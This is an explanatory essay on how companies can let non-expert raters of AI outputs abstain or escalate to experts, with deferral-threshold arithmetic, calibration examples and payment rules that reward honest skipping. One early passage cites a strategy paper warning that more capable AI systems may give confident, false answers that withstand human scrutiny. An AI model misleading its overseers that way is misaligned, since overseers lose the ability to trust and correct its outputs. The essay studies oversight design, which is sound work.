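# "Cannot judge" and "ask an expert" options for non-expert overseers of AI, and how to reward their honest use

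## When should a non-expert overseer decline to judge or call an expert?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge whether the systems' answers are correct, better than other answers, or safe to carry out. Much of this work falls to non-expert overseers ("novices"), who lack specialist knowledge of the field they are judging. When a question is beyond a novice's competence, the novice can guess or defer. Deferral includes abstention, where the novice gives no verdict ("cannot judge", "skip"), and escalation, where the novice sends the case to a more expert judge. Whether novices guess or defer affects how many wrong answers get through and how much expert time checking takes.

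In December 2024, a dispute arose over whether contractors rating answers from Gemini, Google's AI model, could skip prompts outside their expertise. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, and their guidelines had let them skip any prompt for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, Google then reversed the instruction to "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt only if much of its information was missing or if it had harmful content that needed a special consent form. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their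 area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who receives a niche cardiology question. The contractor could have skipped it under the old guidelines but had to rate the answer under the new ones. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google replied that raters also assess style and format, which requires no knowledge of cardiology, and that the ratings do not directly change its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Other verdicts are used in training. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were trained partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, workers did "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to an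 excerpt from Anthropic's documentation on ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies. In live approval, a verdict decides whether an AI's action goes ahead. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A wrong verdict in live approval does harm immediately, while in training it is one bad example among many.

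The novice's difficulty will probably grow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, argues that supervision gets harder as an AI system's abilities surpass the overseer's. The dangers it lists include confident, false answers that stand up to human scrutiny.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Under forced choice, the novice must give a verdict on every case, so the organisation gets no sign of which verdicts were guesses. Google's 2024 instruction comes close to this, though the note softens it. The note is useful if someone reads it, or if the rating form separates layout from factual accuracy. If the form has one overall score, that score averages a guess about cardiology with a sound opinion about the formatting.

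Forced choice is the usual format for ratings of AI outputs, and Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, worked out what it loses. Suppose 100 raters must answer yes or no to whether a reply is toxic, and 60 answer no. All 60 may be sure of it. Or 50 of them may think "yes" just as defensible, and have picked "no" because they had to pick something. The two situations produce identical data, and the paper contains a proof that no analysis of the forced choices alone can tell them apart. The remedy is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" with the instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with such an option served as well as three ratings without it. (The purpose there was to pick the best "AI judge", a model that grades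 the outputs of other models.)

"Maybe" means that the case has no single right answer, while "cannot judge" means that the novice does not know the answer, although somebody else may. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for software that declines to classify an example. A program may decline because the categories overlap at that point (ambiguity) or because the example is unlike its training data (novelty). An expert can help with a cardiology question that the novice cannot answer, but cannot settle one on which cardiologists disagree. If overseers have a single button for both situations, the organisation cannot tell which cases deserve an expert's time.

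Providing a button also doesn't determine what happens to the case. An organisation may pass it to someone better, as the Gemini contractor assumed happened to skipped prompts, but it may also drop the case, score it as a mistake, give it to another novice who knows no more, or lose track of the abstention. In Civil Comments, a collection of internet comments that people rated for toxicity, the available data put "hard to say" in the same category as "not toxic", so a rater's doubt can't be distinguished from a judgement that the comment is harmless. Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the share of people in that merged category who were assumed to also accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer. If none would, the models Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small made the same allow-or-block decision as the human raters on 61% and 6% of comments respectively. If 40% would,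 Sonnet fell to 42% and Mistral Small rose to 100%. The comments were written by people and stood in for AI outputs, but any rating scheme that records doubt as "no problem" has the same weakness.

Graded confidence is a third design. The novice gives a verdict on every case and states their confidence, meaning their estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. The organisation then decides which verdicts to accept, which to give less weight and which to pass to a second novice or an expert. When experts become busier, it can change the confidence threshold for passing cases on without retraining anyone. However, the threshold is only useful if the estimates are accurate, and novices may adjust their estimates to suit the way they are paid.

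When a novice escalates a case, an expert gives the verdict instead. Every case then gets a verdict, but each escalation takes expert time, and the expert may also be wrong. Deciding whether to escalate therefore means weighing the expert's time and risk of error against the harm that could come from not escalating.

### The deferral threshold

Let p be the novice's confidence in their verdict, L the cost of a wrong verdict, c the cost of an expert's look, and e the share of such cases that the expert gets wrong. If the novice keeps the case, the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the average cost is L(1 − p). If the novice escalates, the organisation pays c for certain and L whenever the expert errs, which comes to c + eL on average. Escalation is cheaper when

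c + eL < L(1 − p),

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < 1 − e − c/L.

The right-hand side is the deferral threshold, the confidence below which the novice should defer. If L = 100, c = 10 and e = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. A novice who is 70% sure expects a cost of 30 from keeping the case and 15 from escalating it, so they should escalate. At 95%, the expected costs are 5 and 15, so the novice should decide the case.

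The threshold falls as the expert's price rises, from 0.94 at c = 1 to 0.70 at c = 25 and 0.50 at c = 45. At 0.50, escalation stops making sense for any yes-or-no question. A novice who thinks their own answer is more likely wrong than right can give the opposite one, so their confidence in a yes-or-no verdict never falls below one half. Even if the expert's time were free, the threshold would be 0.95 rather than 1, because a novice who is surer than that is more reliable on the case than the expert.

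The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the expert's price stays at 10, the threshold rises to 0.94 when L is 1,000 and drops to 0.45 when L is 20, in which case nobody should escalate. A single instruction such as "escalate if unsure" therefore cannot suit both a live approval and a routine training label.

The price c can also reflect a limit on how many cases the expert can take. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, capping the share of cases sent to the second judge is equivalent to setting some price per case. If an expert can see only twenty cases a day, c is in effect higher than their pay, because each case they take keeps out another.

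The idea behind the threshold dates back to at least 1970, when Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to answer. The paper also gives the general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it refuses. Engineers call the refusal a "reject option". Later work usually sets the penalties as *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) does, with 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for a refusal. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in these terms, which is to refuse when the probability of the most likely answer is no more than 1 minus the penalty for refusing.

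Chow's rule gives a fixed penalty for refusing to judge. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), replaced refusal with deferral to an expert, who can also be wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues then added a penalty, c, for each consultation. Their rule defers when the second judge's chance of being right exceeds the first judge's by more than c, which is the inequality above with L set to 1. All these results concern machine classifiers. The same arithmetic applies to people, but a person has to estimate p by introspection, whereas a classifier computes a probability for every case.

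Chow's version is more useful for a "cannot judge" button because it applies whatever happens to the deferred case. If d is the average loss from deferring, the novice should abstain when p < 1 − d/L. The table keeps L at 100, and the other figures are illustrative.

| What happens to the deferred case | Cost of deferring (d) | Defer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation drops it and uses another case instead | 2 | 0.98 |
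| An expert judges it | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.85 |
| Another novice, wrong on 30% of such cases, judges it | 2 + 30 = 32 | 0.68 |
| The AI's answer goes out unchecked, and 40% of such answers are wrong | 40 | 0.60 |
| The organisation scores it as a wrong verdict | 100 | 0 (never) |

A novice should therefore use the "cannot judge" button almost constantly in one workplace and never in another, and cannot use it well without knowing where skipped cases go. In the bottom row, the novice receives a penalty for pressing the button. This effectively forces a choice, since any guess has some chance of being right. How to pay people so that their own threshold matches the organisation's is a separate problem. The error rate in the row with the second novice is probably too low, because cases that one generalist declines are harder than average. A colleague with the same background might get 45% of them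 wrong, in which case the threshold would be 0.53 and passing the case along would hardly ever be worthwhile.

So far e, the expert's error rate, has been the same for every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a judge's own confidence is enough to decide which cases to pass on when the second judge is equally reliable on all of them. Confidence alone can fail when the second judge is a specialist. Suppose the only expert on duty is a cardiologist, wrong on 5% of heart questions and 40% of questions about tax law. The threshold is 0.85 for heart questions and 0.50 for tax questions, so a novice who is 60% sure of both answers should escalate the heart question and keep the tax question. A similar failure occurs on cases without a clear answer, where the novice's low confidence triggers a consultation that doesn't help because both judges do no better than chance. *Learning to Defer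 under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to an expert whose reliability varies over time. If a tired cardiologist's error rate on heart questions rises from 5% to 15% late in a shift, the threshold for those questions should fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

A novice can hardly keep track of how often each expert is right on each kind of case, but the organisation can record this and publish a threshold for calling an expert in each subject. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied classifiers that can pass a case to a second classifier. They found that rules that estimate how much the second classifier will help clearly beat rules that look only at the first one's confidence when the second is a specialist, or when the data are noisy or have changed since training. In ordinary conditions, rules based on confidence alone were highly competitive.

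Novices don't need to hit the threshold exactly either. A wrong choice between judging and deferring loses only the difference between the expected losses of the two options. With the threshold at 0.85, judging a case at a confidence of 0.83 loses an extra 2 units on average, and judging one at 0.55 loses an extra 30. The largest losses come when novices are far less reliable than they believe.

### Calibration and discrimination

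Whether the threshold works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the novice's confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. For example, a calibrated novice is right on 80% of the cases they mark "80% sure". Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right verdicts from their wrong ones. People often confuse the two, but a novice can have either without the other.

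Suppose two novices, Ada and Ben, would each get 30 of 100 cases wrong if they judged them all, but each defers on 20. Ada has some sense of where she is weak, and 15 of the 20 cases she defers on are ones she would have got wrong. That leaves 15 errors in the 80 cases she judges, so she gets 65 right, or 81%. Ben defers at random, so only about 6 of his 20 are cases he would have got wrong. That leaves about 24 errors in the 80 cases he judges, and his accuracy stays at 70%.

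*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015), a paper on machine classifiers, calls a reject true if the classifier would have been wrong and false if it would have been right. In these terms, Ada made 15 true rejects and 5 false ones, and Ben made 6 true and 14 false. An ideal reject option would remove only errors.

Suppose an expert with a 5% error rate takes the deferred cases. The expert gets 19 of each 20 right, so the final tally is 84 correct verdicts out of 100 for Ada and 75 for Ben, against 70 if neither had deferred. Ben's deferrals helped a little because the expert is better than Ben on any case. Whether deferring was worthwhile depends on c, the cost of calling the expert. At c = 25, an escalated case costs 30 on average, the same as a case Ben keeps, so Ben's deferrals gain nothing, while Ada's save 900 units over the hundred cases. At c = 10, Ada's deferrals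 save 1,200 units and Ben's save 300, but both should have deferred more. Ada's remaining cases cost almost 19 each on average, and the expert would have handled them for 15. Accuracy on the cases a novice keeps is therefore a poor measure on its own, because a novice can raise it by keeping only the easiest few.

If Ben writes "70% sure" on every case and is right on 70% of them, he is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence is useless for choosing which cases to defer. A novice can also have the opposite problem. Someone might write 99% on every right verdict and 95% on every wrong one, which perfectly separates right verdicts from wrong ones, yet they would never defer at a threshold of 0.85.

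Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. An organisation can mix in gold questions, which are cases with a known answer hidden among the others, and measure how often a given person is right when they say "95%". In this example, it would then move the cut-off to 97% and catch every error. This adjustment wouldn't help Ben, because his confidence ratings don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones.

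The gold questions have to resemble the cases that matter. Jitkrittum and colleagues list a change in the type of case as one condition under which a classifier's confidence misleads. Similarly, a novice whose confidence is accurate on everyday facts may be badly overconfident about drug doses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of software that classifies remote-sensing images, suggests a partial remedy. It shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class of image gives a better balance of errors and refusals. Human overseers could likewise have a separate threshold for each subject, stricter where gold questions have shown them to be overconfident.

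Human judges often know that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). A novice who knows nothing about cardiology, but knows that the AI gets 90% of such questions right, can approve every answer with an honest confidence of 0.90. That is above the 0.85 threshold, so the rule never has them escalate, and one in ten of the answers they approve is wrong. The rule is correct at the costs assumed here, since an approval costs 10 on average and an escalation costs 15, but the organisation would get the same result without paying the novice. Oversight of a mostly reliable system adds value only if the overseer notices something about the particular answer that moves their confidence away from the average.

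How a case is presented may affect a judge's calibration. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which judges answered questions about a short story they had not read. Either two debaters argued for opposing answers, or a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated with two debaters. The debaters were people, many from a university debating team, so the task was only analogous to judging AI outputs. In a later study with AI debaters, human judges were reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident.

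### What deferral can lose

By the rule above, a novice who is 60% sure should defer whenever an expert is available at a moderate price. Yet 60% is better than a coin toss, and combining many such judgments makes them more accurate. If 11 novices judge a yes-or-no case independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 25 novices it is right about 85% of the time, which reaches the threshold even though each novice alone is far below it. The organisation gets none of this evidence if all 25 press "cannot judge".

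Guerdan and colleagues found in simulation that decisions to allow or block an AI output based on a single rating disagreed with the whole rater population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of an AI judge more than any other change they tried. They used what raters would decide as a group as the standard, which suits judgments about toxicity better than questions about cardiology, where the whole group may be mistaken.

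The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the 25 novices err independently. If an answer is wrong in a way that sounds right to anyone without medical training, they will all make the same mistake, and the majority will be wrong by a large margin. Pooling guesses works when novices err for different reasons, but when an answer is fluent and systematically misleading, asking one expert helps more than collecting any number of novice votes.

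An organisation can ask a novice to give a tentative judgement and also defer ("probably wrong, 60%, send to an expert"). This keeps the weak evidence and still flags the case, which is a reason to prefer graded confidence to a bare "cannot judge" button. The same reasoning is the best defence of Google's instruction to rate the understandable parts and add a note, as long as the note stays attached to the rating when someone averages the ratings.

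Dropping cases causes a different loss, because novices do not skip at random. If 200 of 1,000 prompts need specialist knowledge and novices skip 150 of those, the specialist share of the remaining data falls from 20% to about 6%. A model trained on the remaining verdicts gets the least correction on the questions its overseers could not follow. Hendrickx and colleagues note that many machine-learned models extrapolate poorly to kinds of input absent from their training data.

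If the organisation uses the novices' verdicts to test the AI, the score comes out too high. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of the 800 ordinary prompts and 70% of the 200 specialist ones, so its true accuracy is 90%. If the novices skip 150 of the specialist prompts, its accuracy on the remaining 850 is 93.5%, even if every verdict they give is correct. To correct the score, the organisation can have an expert judge a random 30 of the 150 skipped prompts and count each of those verdicts five times. This costs less than having experts judge all 150.

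## How can pay or scoring make honest deferral the best choice?

An organisation that has worked out its deferral threshold still has to get novices to act on it, and the usual ways of paying them don't encourage this. Novices who are paid a fixed sum per completed rating earn as much from a guess as from a sound verdict, and nothing from a skip. Novices who are paid only for correct verdicts have more reason to be careful, but they still earn more by guessing than by skipping, since even a wild guess is sometimes right. The organisation can fix this by rewarding skips, using scoring theory to set the amount.

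Most of that theory comes from crowdsourcing, where people label photographs or transcribe recordings for small sums, and from models of call centres and family doctors. It applies only by analogy to judging AI outputs. The exception, described below, is a pay scheme for people who correct AI-written video captions, though these people are trained specialists.

### Scoring one question

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a skip T, a number between 0 and 1. A novice with confidence p scores p on average by answering and T by skipping. Answering therefore gives the higher average score only when p > T, so the payer sets the threshold by setting the value of a skip. For the threshold of 0.85 in the earlier example, a skip should earn 85% of what a right answer earns.

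Examiners often prefer to give nothing for a blank and take marks off for a mistake. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for a skip and −T/(1 − T) for a wrong answer, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × T/(1 − T),

which is above zero exactly when p > T. This is the same rule in different units: subtract T from each of the earlier scores, divide by 1 − T, and the new ones come out. The penalty grows quickly with the threshold. It is 1 at T = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 5.7 at 0.85 and 19 at 0.95.

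If a right answer scores a, a skip b and a wrong answer c, novices do best to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold of (b − c)/(a − c). These values have to include everything the novice expects to gain or lose, not only pay. For example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 give a threshold of 0.75. If novices believe that supervisors give less work to people who skip a lot, and they put that loss at 0.10 per skip, a skip is worth 0.65 to them and they will answer whenever they are more than 65% sure. If they instead fear that a mistake could get them dismissed, and put that loss at 0.25 per wrong answer, their threshold is (0.75 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

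An organisation that wants a stated confidence for every verdict, so that it can choose the threshold later, needs a different kind of rule. One option is a version of the score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A novice who states confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. If the novice's real confidence is p, the average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. Someone who is 70% sure averages 0.79 by saying so and 0.71 by claiming 99%. Statisticians call such a rule "strictly proper" because honesty is the only way to get the highest average score.

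### Double or nothing

All these rules depend on the right answer, which the payer doesn't have for most cases. Payers therefore base the pay only on gold questions, whose answers they already know. The obvious method is to add up the scores. With three gold questions, T = 0.75 and a maximum of 80 cents, each right gold answer earns 26.7 cents, each skip 20 and each wrong answer nothing. This additive rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting earns the most on average, but it also pays people well for doing no work. Somebody who skips everything collects 60 cents, and somebody who clicks at random on two-option questions averages 40.

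Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a rule that keeps the incentive and wastes less. They added one mild requirement, which they call "no free lunch": if a worker answers at least one gold question and every gold answer they give is wrong, they get the minimum payment. Their rule scores each gold question 1/T if right, 1 if skipped and 0 if wrong, and multiplies the scores together:

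payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (product of the scores),

where G is the number of gold questions. In the example the minimum is zero, so the worker starts with 80 × 0.75³, or about 34 cents. Every right gold answer raises this by a third, to 45, 60 and finally 80 cents. A skip leaves it alone, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to nothing. When T is one half, each right answer doubles the money, hence the name.

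| What the worker does | Double or nothing (cents) | Additive rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets all three gold questions right | 80 | 80 |
| Answers all three, 95% sure of each | 69 on average | 76 on average |
| Skips everything | 34 | 60 |
| Guesses everything, two options each | 10 on average | 40 on average |
| Gets one wrong and skips two | 0 | 40 |

The rule is incentive-compatible because answering a question with confidence p multiplies the expected payment by p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T, while skipping multiplies it by 1. So answering raises the expected payment if p is above T and lowers it if p is below T. Suppose a novice is 90% sure of one gold question and 60% sure of the other two. Answering only the first brings an expected 40.5 cents, skipping everything brings 34, and answering all three brings 26. The worker doesn't know which questions are gold, but the same choices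 are best for every possible set of gold questions, so they are also best on average.

More surprisingly, no other rule does the job. Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies no free lunch. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence on some question is exactly T, and who must therefore be indifferent between answering it and skipping it. This gives an equation that holds whatever happened on the other gold questions:

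T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = (payment if skipped).

Under no free lunch, a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest receives the minimum payment, which we can call zero. If they also answer one of the skipped questions, the equation requires the payments for getting it right and getting it wrong to average to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step for each remaining question shows that one wrong answer makes the payment zero whatever else the worker did. The equation then becomes (payment if right) = (payment if skipped)/T, so each right answer must multiply the payment by 1/T. The starting amount is set so that getting every gold question right earns the maximum payment.

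So the rule's harshness comes from two requirements that both look mild. An organisation that thinks losing a whole bonus for one mistake is too severe must either pay something to people whose gold answers are all wrong or accept that some people will gain by guessing.

Shah and Zhou also have a less harsh version with several levels of confidence. In one of their tasks, workers marked each answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", or chose "I don't know". An "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if right and by 0 if wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied it by 1.4 if right and by 0.5 if wrong, and "I don't know" left it unchanged. These multipliers imply that, for a worker with confidence p in an answer, "moderately sure" gives a higher expected bonus than "I don't know" when 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1, or when p is above about 0.56. "Absolutely sure" gives a higher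 expected bonus than "moderately sure" when 1.5p > 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.83.

This version also has a uniqueness proof. It uses a weaker no-free-lunch condition, under which the worker gets the minimum payment if they marked all their gold answers with the highest confidence and all were wrong. Shah and Zhou ask for a few confidence levels instead of an exact percentage, citing psychological evidence that people are more comfortable with coarse answers. A "moderately sure" answer also keeps weak evidence that would be lost if the worker skipped the question.

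### Paying people who know nothing about the case

Under double or nothing, somebody who skips every question still earns 34 cents. A payer might reasonably want to prevent this, since skipping everything produces no labels. Shah and Zhou considered a slightly stronger condition, under which a worker with no right gold answers gets the minimum. It differs from the original condition only in that it also covers workers who skip all the gold questions, but no incentive-compatible payment rule can satisfy it.

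Consider a worker whose confidence is below T on every question, and who should therefore skip them all. Doing so earns the minimum for certain. But the rule must pay more than the minimum for some pattern of answers, or nobody would have a reason to answer anything. A worker who guesses has at least a small chance of producing that pattern and can't earn less than the minimum, so they guess instead of skipping.

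The stronger condition also fails for workers who know some of the answers, if only some of the questions are gold. Under this condition, honest incentives require that a worker with one right answer, one wrong answer and the rest skipped gets the minimum. But sometimes the gold questions include the one answered correctly and not the one answered wrongly, so the payment for a single right gold answer must also be the minimum. A worker who is sure of only one question then has no reason to answer it. The condition can work if every question is gold and the worker's confidence is above the threshold on at least one of them, but then the payer already knows all the answers. It never works with several levels of confidence.

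This matters for novices because a novice given a batch of cardiology questions may well be below the threshold on all of them. If the organisation treats "cannot judge" as unfinished work and pays nothing for it, nothing else in the pay scheme will stop that person from guessing. An honest "cannot judge" therefore has to earn more than the minimum payment.

The payment for skipping everything can be small. Shah and Zhou proved that, for a given maximum payment, no incentive-compatible rule pays less than theirs to somebody who skips every question. With three gold questions and T = 0.75, that minimum is 34 cents out of 80. Where mistakes are serious enough to call for T = 0.95, it rises to 69 cents, so the organisation pays nearly the full rate for no verdicts. Adding gold questions lowers the minimum. With ten of them and T = 0.75, it is under 5 cents, but a careful novice who is rightly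 95% sure of every answer then has a 40% chance of losing the whole bonus.

A separate wage for the novice's time would soften this. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the threshold, so an organisation can pay a decent hourly rate and use the scoring rule only for a bonus. The wage does attract people who want to collect it while skipping everything. Capping skips is a bad defence, because a novice who reaches the cap is again forced to choose an answer. It would be better to let novices decline a subject before they start, and to stop sending cardiology questions to someone who skips nine in ten of them.

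### Paying for escalation

Once an expert judges an escalated case, it becomes a gold question, meaning one with a known answer. The cases that novices don't escalate go unchecked unless the organisation audits a sample of them. The organisation can use the expert's verdict to set pay, but it must do so carefully.

An organisation that asks for a tentative verdict with each escalation can pay a flat amount for escalating, plus a small reward if the tentative verdict is right. If a correct kept verdict earns 1 and a correct tentative verdict earns 0.1, the flat amount should be 0.9 × T, where T is the confidence threshold for keeping a case. For a threshold of 0.85, the flat amount is 0.765. A novice who is 85% confident then expects 0.765 + 0.085 = 0.85 from escalating, the same as from keeping the case. This method is sounder than paying a bonus when the expert overturns the tentative verdict.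 Such a bonus is meant to reward escalations that prevent errors, but it pays novices to report the opposite of what they think. A novice who is 70% sure that the answer is "yes" would have a 30% chance of the bonus by writing "yes" and a 70% chance by writing "no".

Many organisations look at the rate of escalation instead of individual cases because it is easy to count. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, modelled this for a "gatekeeper", a front-line worker such as a family doctor who either deals with a customer's problem or refers it to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. The firm can calculate the best referral rate from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist. The gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how able they are, but the firm can't see either.

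In this model, a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and the firm may need to add a bonus for the number of customers served. The rate doesn't measure speed, so a gatekeeper can hit the target while handling few people. A rate target is also weak when gatekeepers are poor judges of their own work. Ada and Ben, the two novices in the earlier example, both deferred on 20% of their cases, so a bonus for that rate would pay them the same even though Ada chose her cases far better.

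Ability varies too, and an escalation rate that suits a medical student is too low for someone with no training. According to Shumsky and Pinker, a firm with two types of gatekeeper can still get the best result by offering two contracts, with each type picking the one meant for it, or a single contract that leads both to the right decisions. The per-case score of 1, T and 0 also accommodates differences in ability, because everyone faces the same threshold and those who know less will escalate more often without a quota. The score depends on the payer finding out which kept verdicts were wrong. A call centre may learn of a mistake when the customer rings back, but a wrongly approved AI answer may never be discovered without an audit.

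The payment for an escalation should also vary with the value of the case. *Referrals*, by Garicano and Santos, studies people who diagnose an opportunity and can pass it to somebody more talented. The diagnoser knows more about the opportunity than the recipient would, so fixed-price contracts fail to produce efficient referrals when the diagnoser is underqualified. Something similar can happen with overseers. Suppose a correct verdict earns 100 cents on an important case and 10 cents on a routine one, a wrong verdict earns nothing, and any escalation earns 8.5 cents. A novice then earns more on average by keeping a routine case only if their chance of being right is above 85%. For an important case that threshold is only 8.5%, so the novice will keep it even if almost certain to get it wrong. Paying a fixed fraction of the case's value for each escalation avoids this. The fraction should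 match the threshold for each subject, so it should be lower where the available expert is weak.

A novice who is unsure can also investigate a case further before deciding, but small bonuses give little reason to do so. Multiplying every payment by the same factor doesn't change how sure a novice must be for giving a verdict to pay better than deferring. Bonuses of a few cents therefore set the same threshold for deferring as bonuses of many dollars, but they give a much weaker reason to work. Suppose a novice earns 20 cents for a correct verdict and 17 cents for escalating, in a workplace where a wrong verdict costs 100 dollars, expert review costs 10 dollars and the expert errs 5% of the time. Ten minutes of reading has an even chance of making the novice 95% sure, and otherwise leaves them as unsure as before. The reading saves the organisation 5 dollars on average but earns the novice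 only 1 cent. Malcomson (2004), in *Health Service Gatekeepers*, found a related problem in medicine. Incentive contracts give gatekeepers too little reason to investigate when the expected cost of treatment exceeds its benefit. A fixed fee that must cover any treatment gives them too much reason to investigate when the expected cost is below the benefit.

So far a charge for escalating and a reward for not escalating have been treated as interchangeable. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) suggests that people respond to them differently. In its online simulation of a call centre, each participant had a fixed amount of time and earned 100 points for every request they resolved. The first attempt took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, the participant could transfer the request or make a slower second attempt that was sure to succeed. In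 one group there was no charge for transfers and the second attempt took 25 units. In another there was a charge of 10 points per transfer and the second attempt took 30 units. In both groups, always transferring earned 12.5% more per unit of time than never transferring, yet participants transferred 65% of the unresolved requests in the first group and 55% in the second.

Across all conditions, the charge lowered the transfer rate by about 14 percentage points more than the money justified, measured at the point where transferring and continuing paid the same. The gap was only two points in a pair of conditions where transferring was worth about 25% more, perhaps because the right choice was easier to see. Participants were deciding how to spend time, not whether a verdict was correct, so the result applies only loosely to AI oversight. Still, it suggests that an organisation worried about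 under-escalation should raise the reward for correctly keeping a case before it charges for calling the expert.

Hathaway and colleagues began with a real bank where managers had introduced a scorecard linking transfers to bonuses and shift assignments. For one type of call, agents' transfer rates had ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. The median fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Agents respond to such schemes, but a lower rate could mean fewer needless transfers or more customers stuck with agents who couldn't help them.

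The expert's pay also matters, because an expert who earns a fee per case has no reason to point out that the novice could have handled it. Griebenow and Kifmann modelled referrals between family doctors and specialists, and found that it may be best to pay the family doctor extra for treating a patient without referral, or to pay the specialist extra for sending patients back. In AI oversight, paying experts to return easy cases would let the organisation measure over-escalation, which it otherwise could not do.

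### A two-tier scheme in use

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays annotators and reviewers according to what the reviewers find. An AI model drafts a caption for a short video. An annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the caption. A reviewer, promoted from the best annotators, then checks every critique and every revised caption. The annotators mostly come from film, design or game production, and train for one and a half to three months.

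An annotator earns $30 for a set of 50 captions, with a $5 bonus for high accuracy and deductions for low accuracy. A reviewer starts at $15 and earns more the worse the annotator did.

| Accuracy the reviewer finds | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more on every task | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Below 90% on some task, but above 70% on all | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 70% or less on some task | $25 | $25 | $50 |
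| 50% or less on some task | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 30% or less on some task | $15 | $35 | $50 |

The annotator and reviewer split a fixed total, so every dollar a reviewer gains by finding errors comes out of the annotator's pay. This gives reviewers a reason to check carefully, but also to report errors that aren't there. To limit this abuse, annotators can appeal to the managers, who also check reviewers' work at random. A reviewer whose batch has major problems must redo it, and three such incidents lead to suspension. The incentive to check is weakest when annotators are good, because a reviewer who approves an excellent set with little checking earns the same 15 dollars as one who studies it.

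Cen and colleagues found that a model trained on reviewed critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on critiques before review. This difference measures the benefit of review. Nobody ran the same scheme with flat pay, so we don't know how much the bonuses contributed.

In the caption scheme, reviewers check every caption, whereas Shumsky and Pinker's gatekeeper chooses which cases to refer to an expert. The annotator's pay depends only on being right. Cen and colleagues describe no payment for flagging a doubtful caption, so an annotator who says "I'm not sure whether the camera is tilting here" gains nothing over one who guesses. That does little harm while every caption is checked. If the volume grew until reviewers could check only a fifth of the captions, flags would be the natural way to choose which ones, and a flag would then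 need to pay more than a wrong caption but less than a correct one.

Whether a good contract exists also depends on who employs the two tiers. *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) shows that a client who outsources only the gatekeepers, or only the experts, can write a contract that gets the best result. If the client outsources both to one vendor, such a contract may not exist. An AI company that hires its raters and specialist reviewers through the same contractor is in this position.

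### Where the assumptions fail

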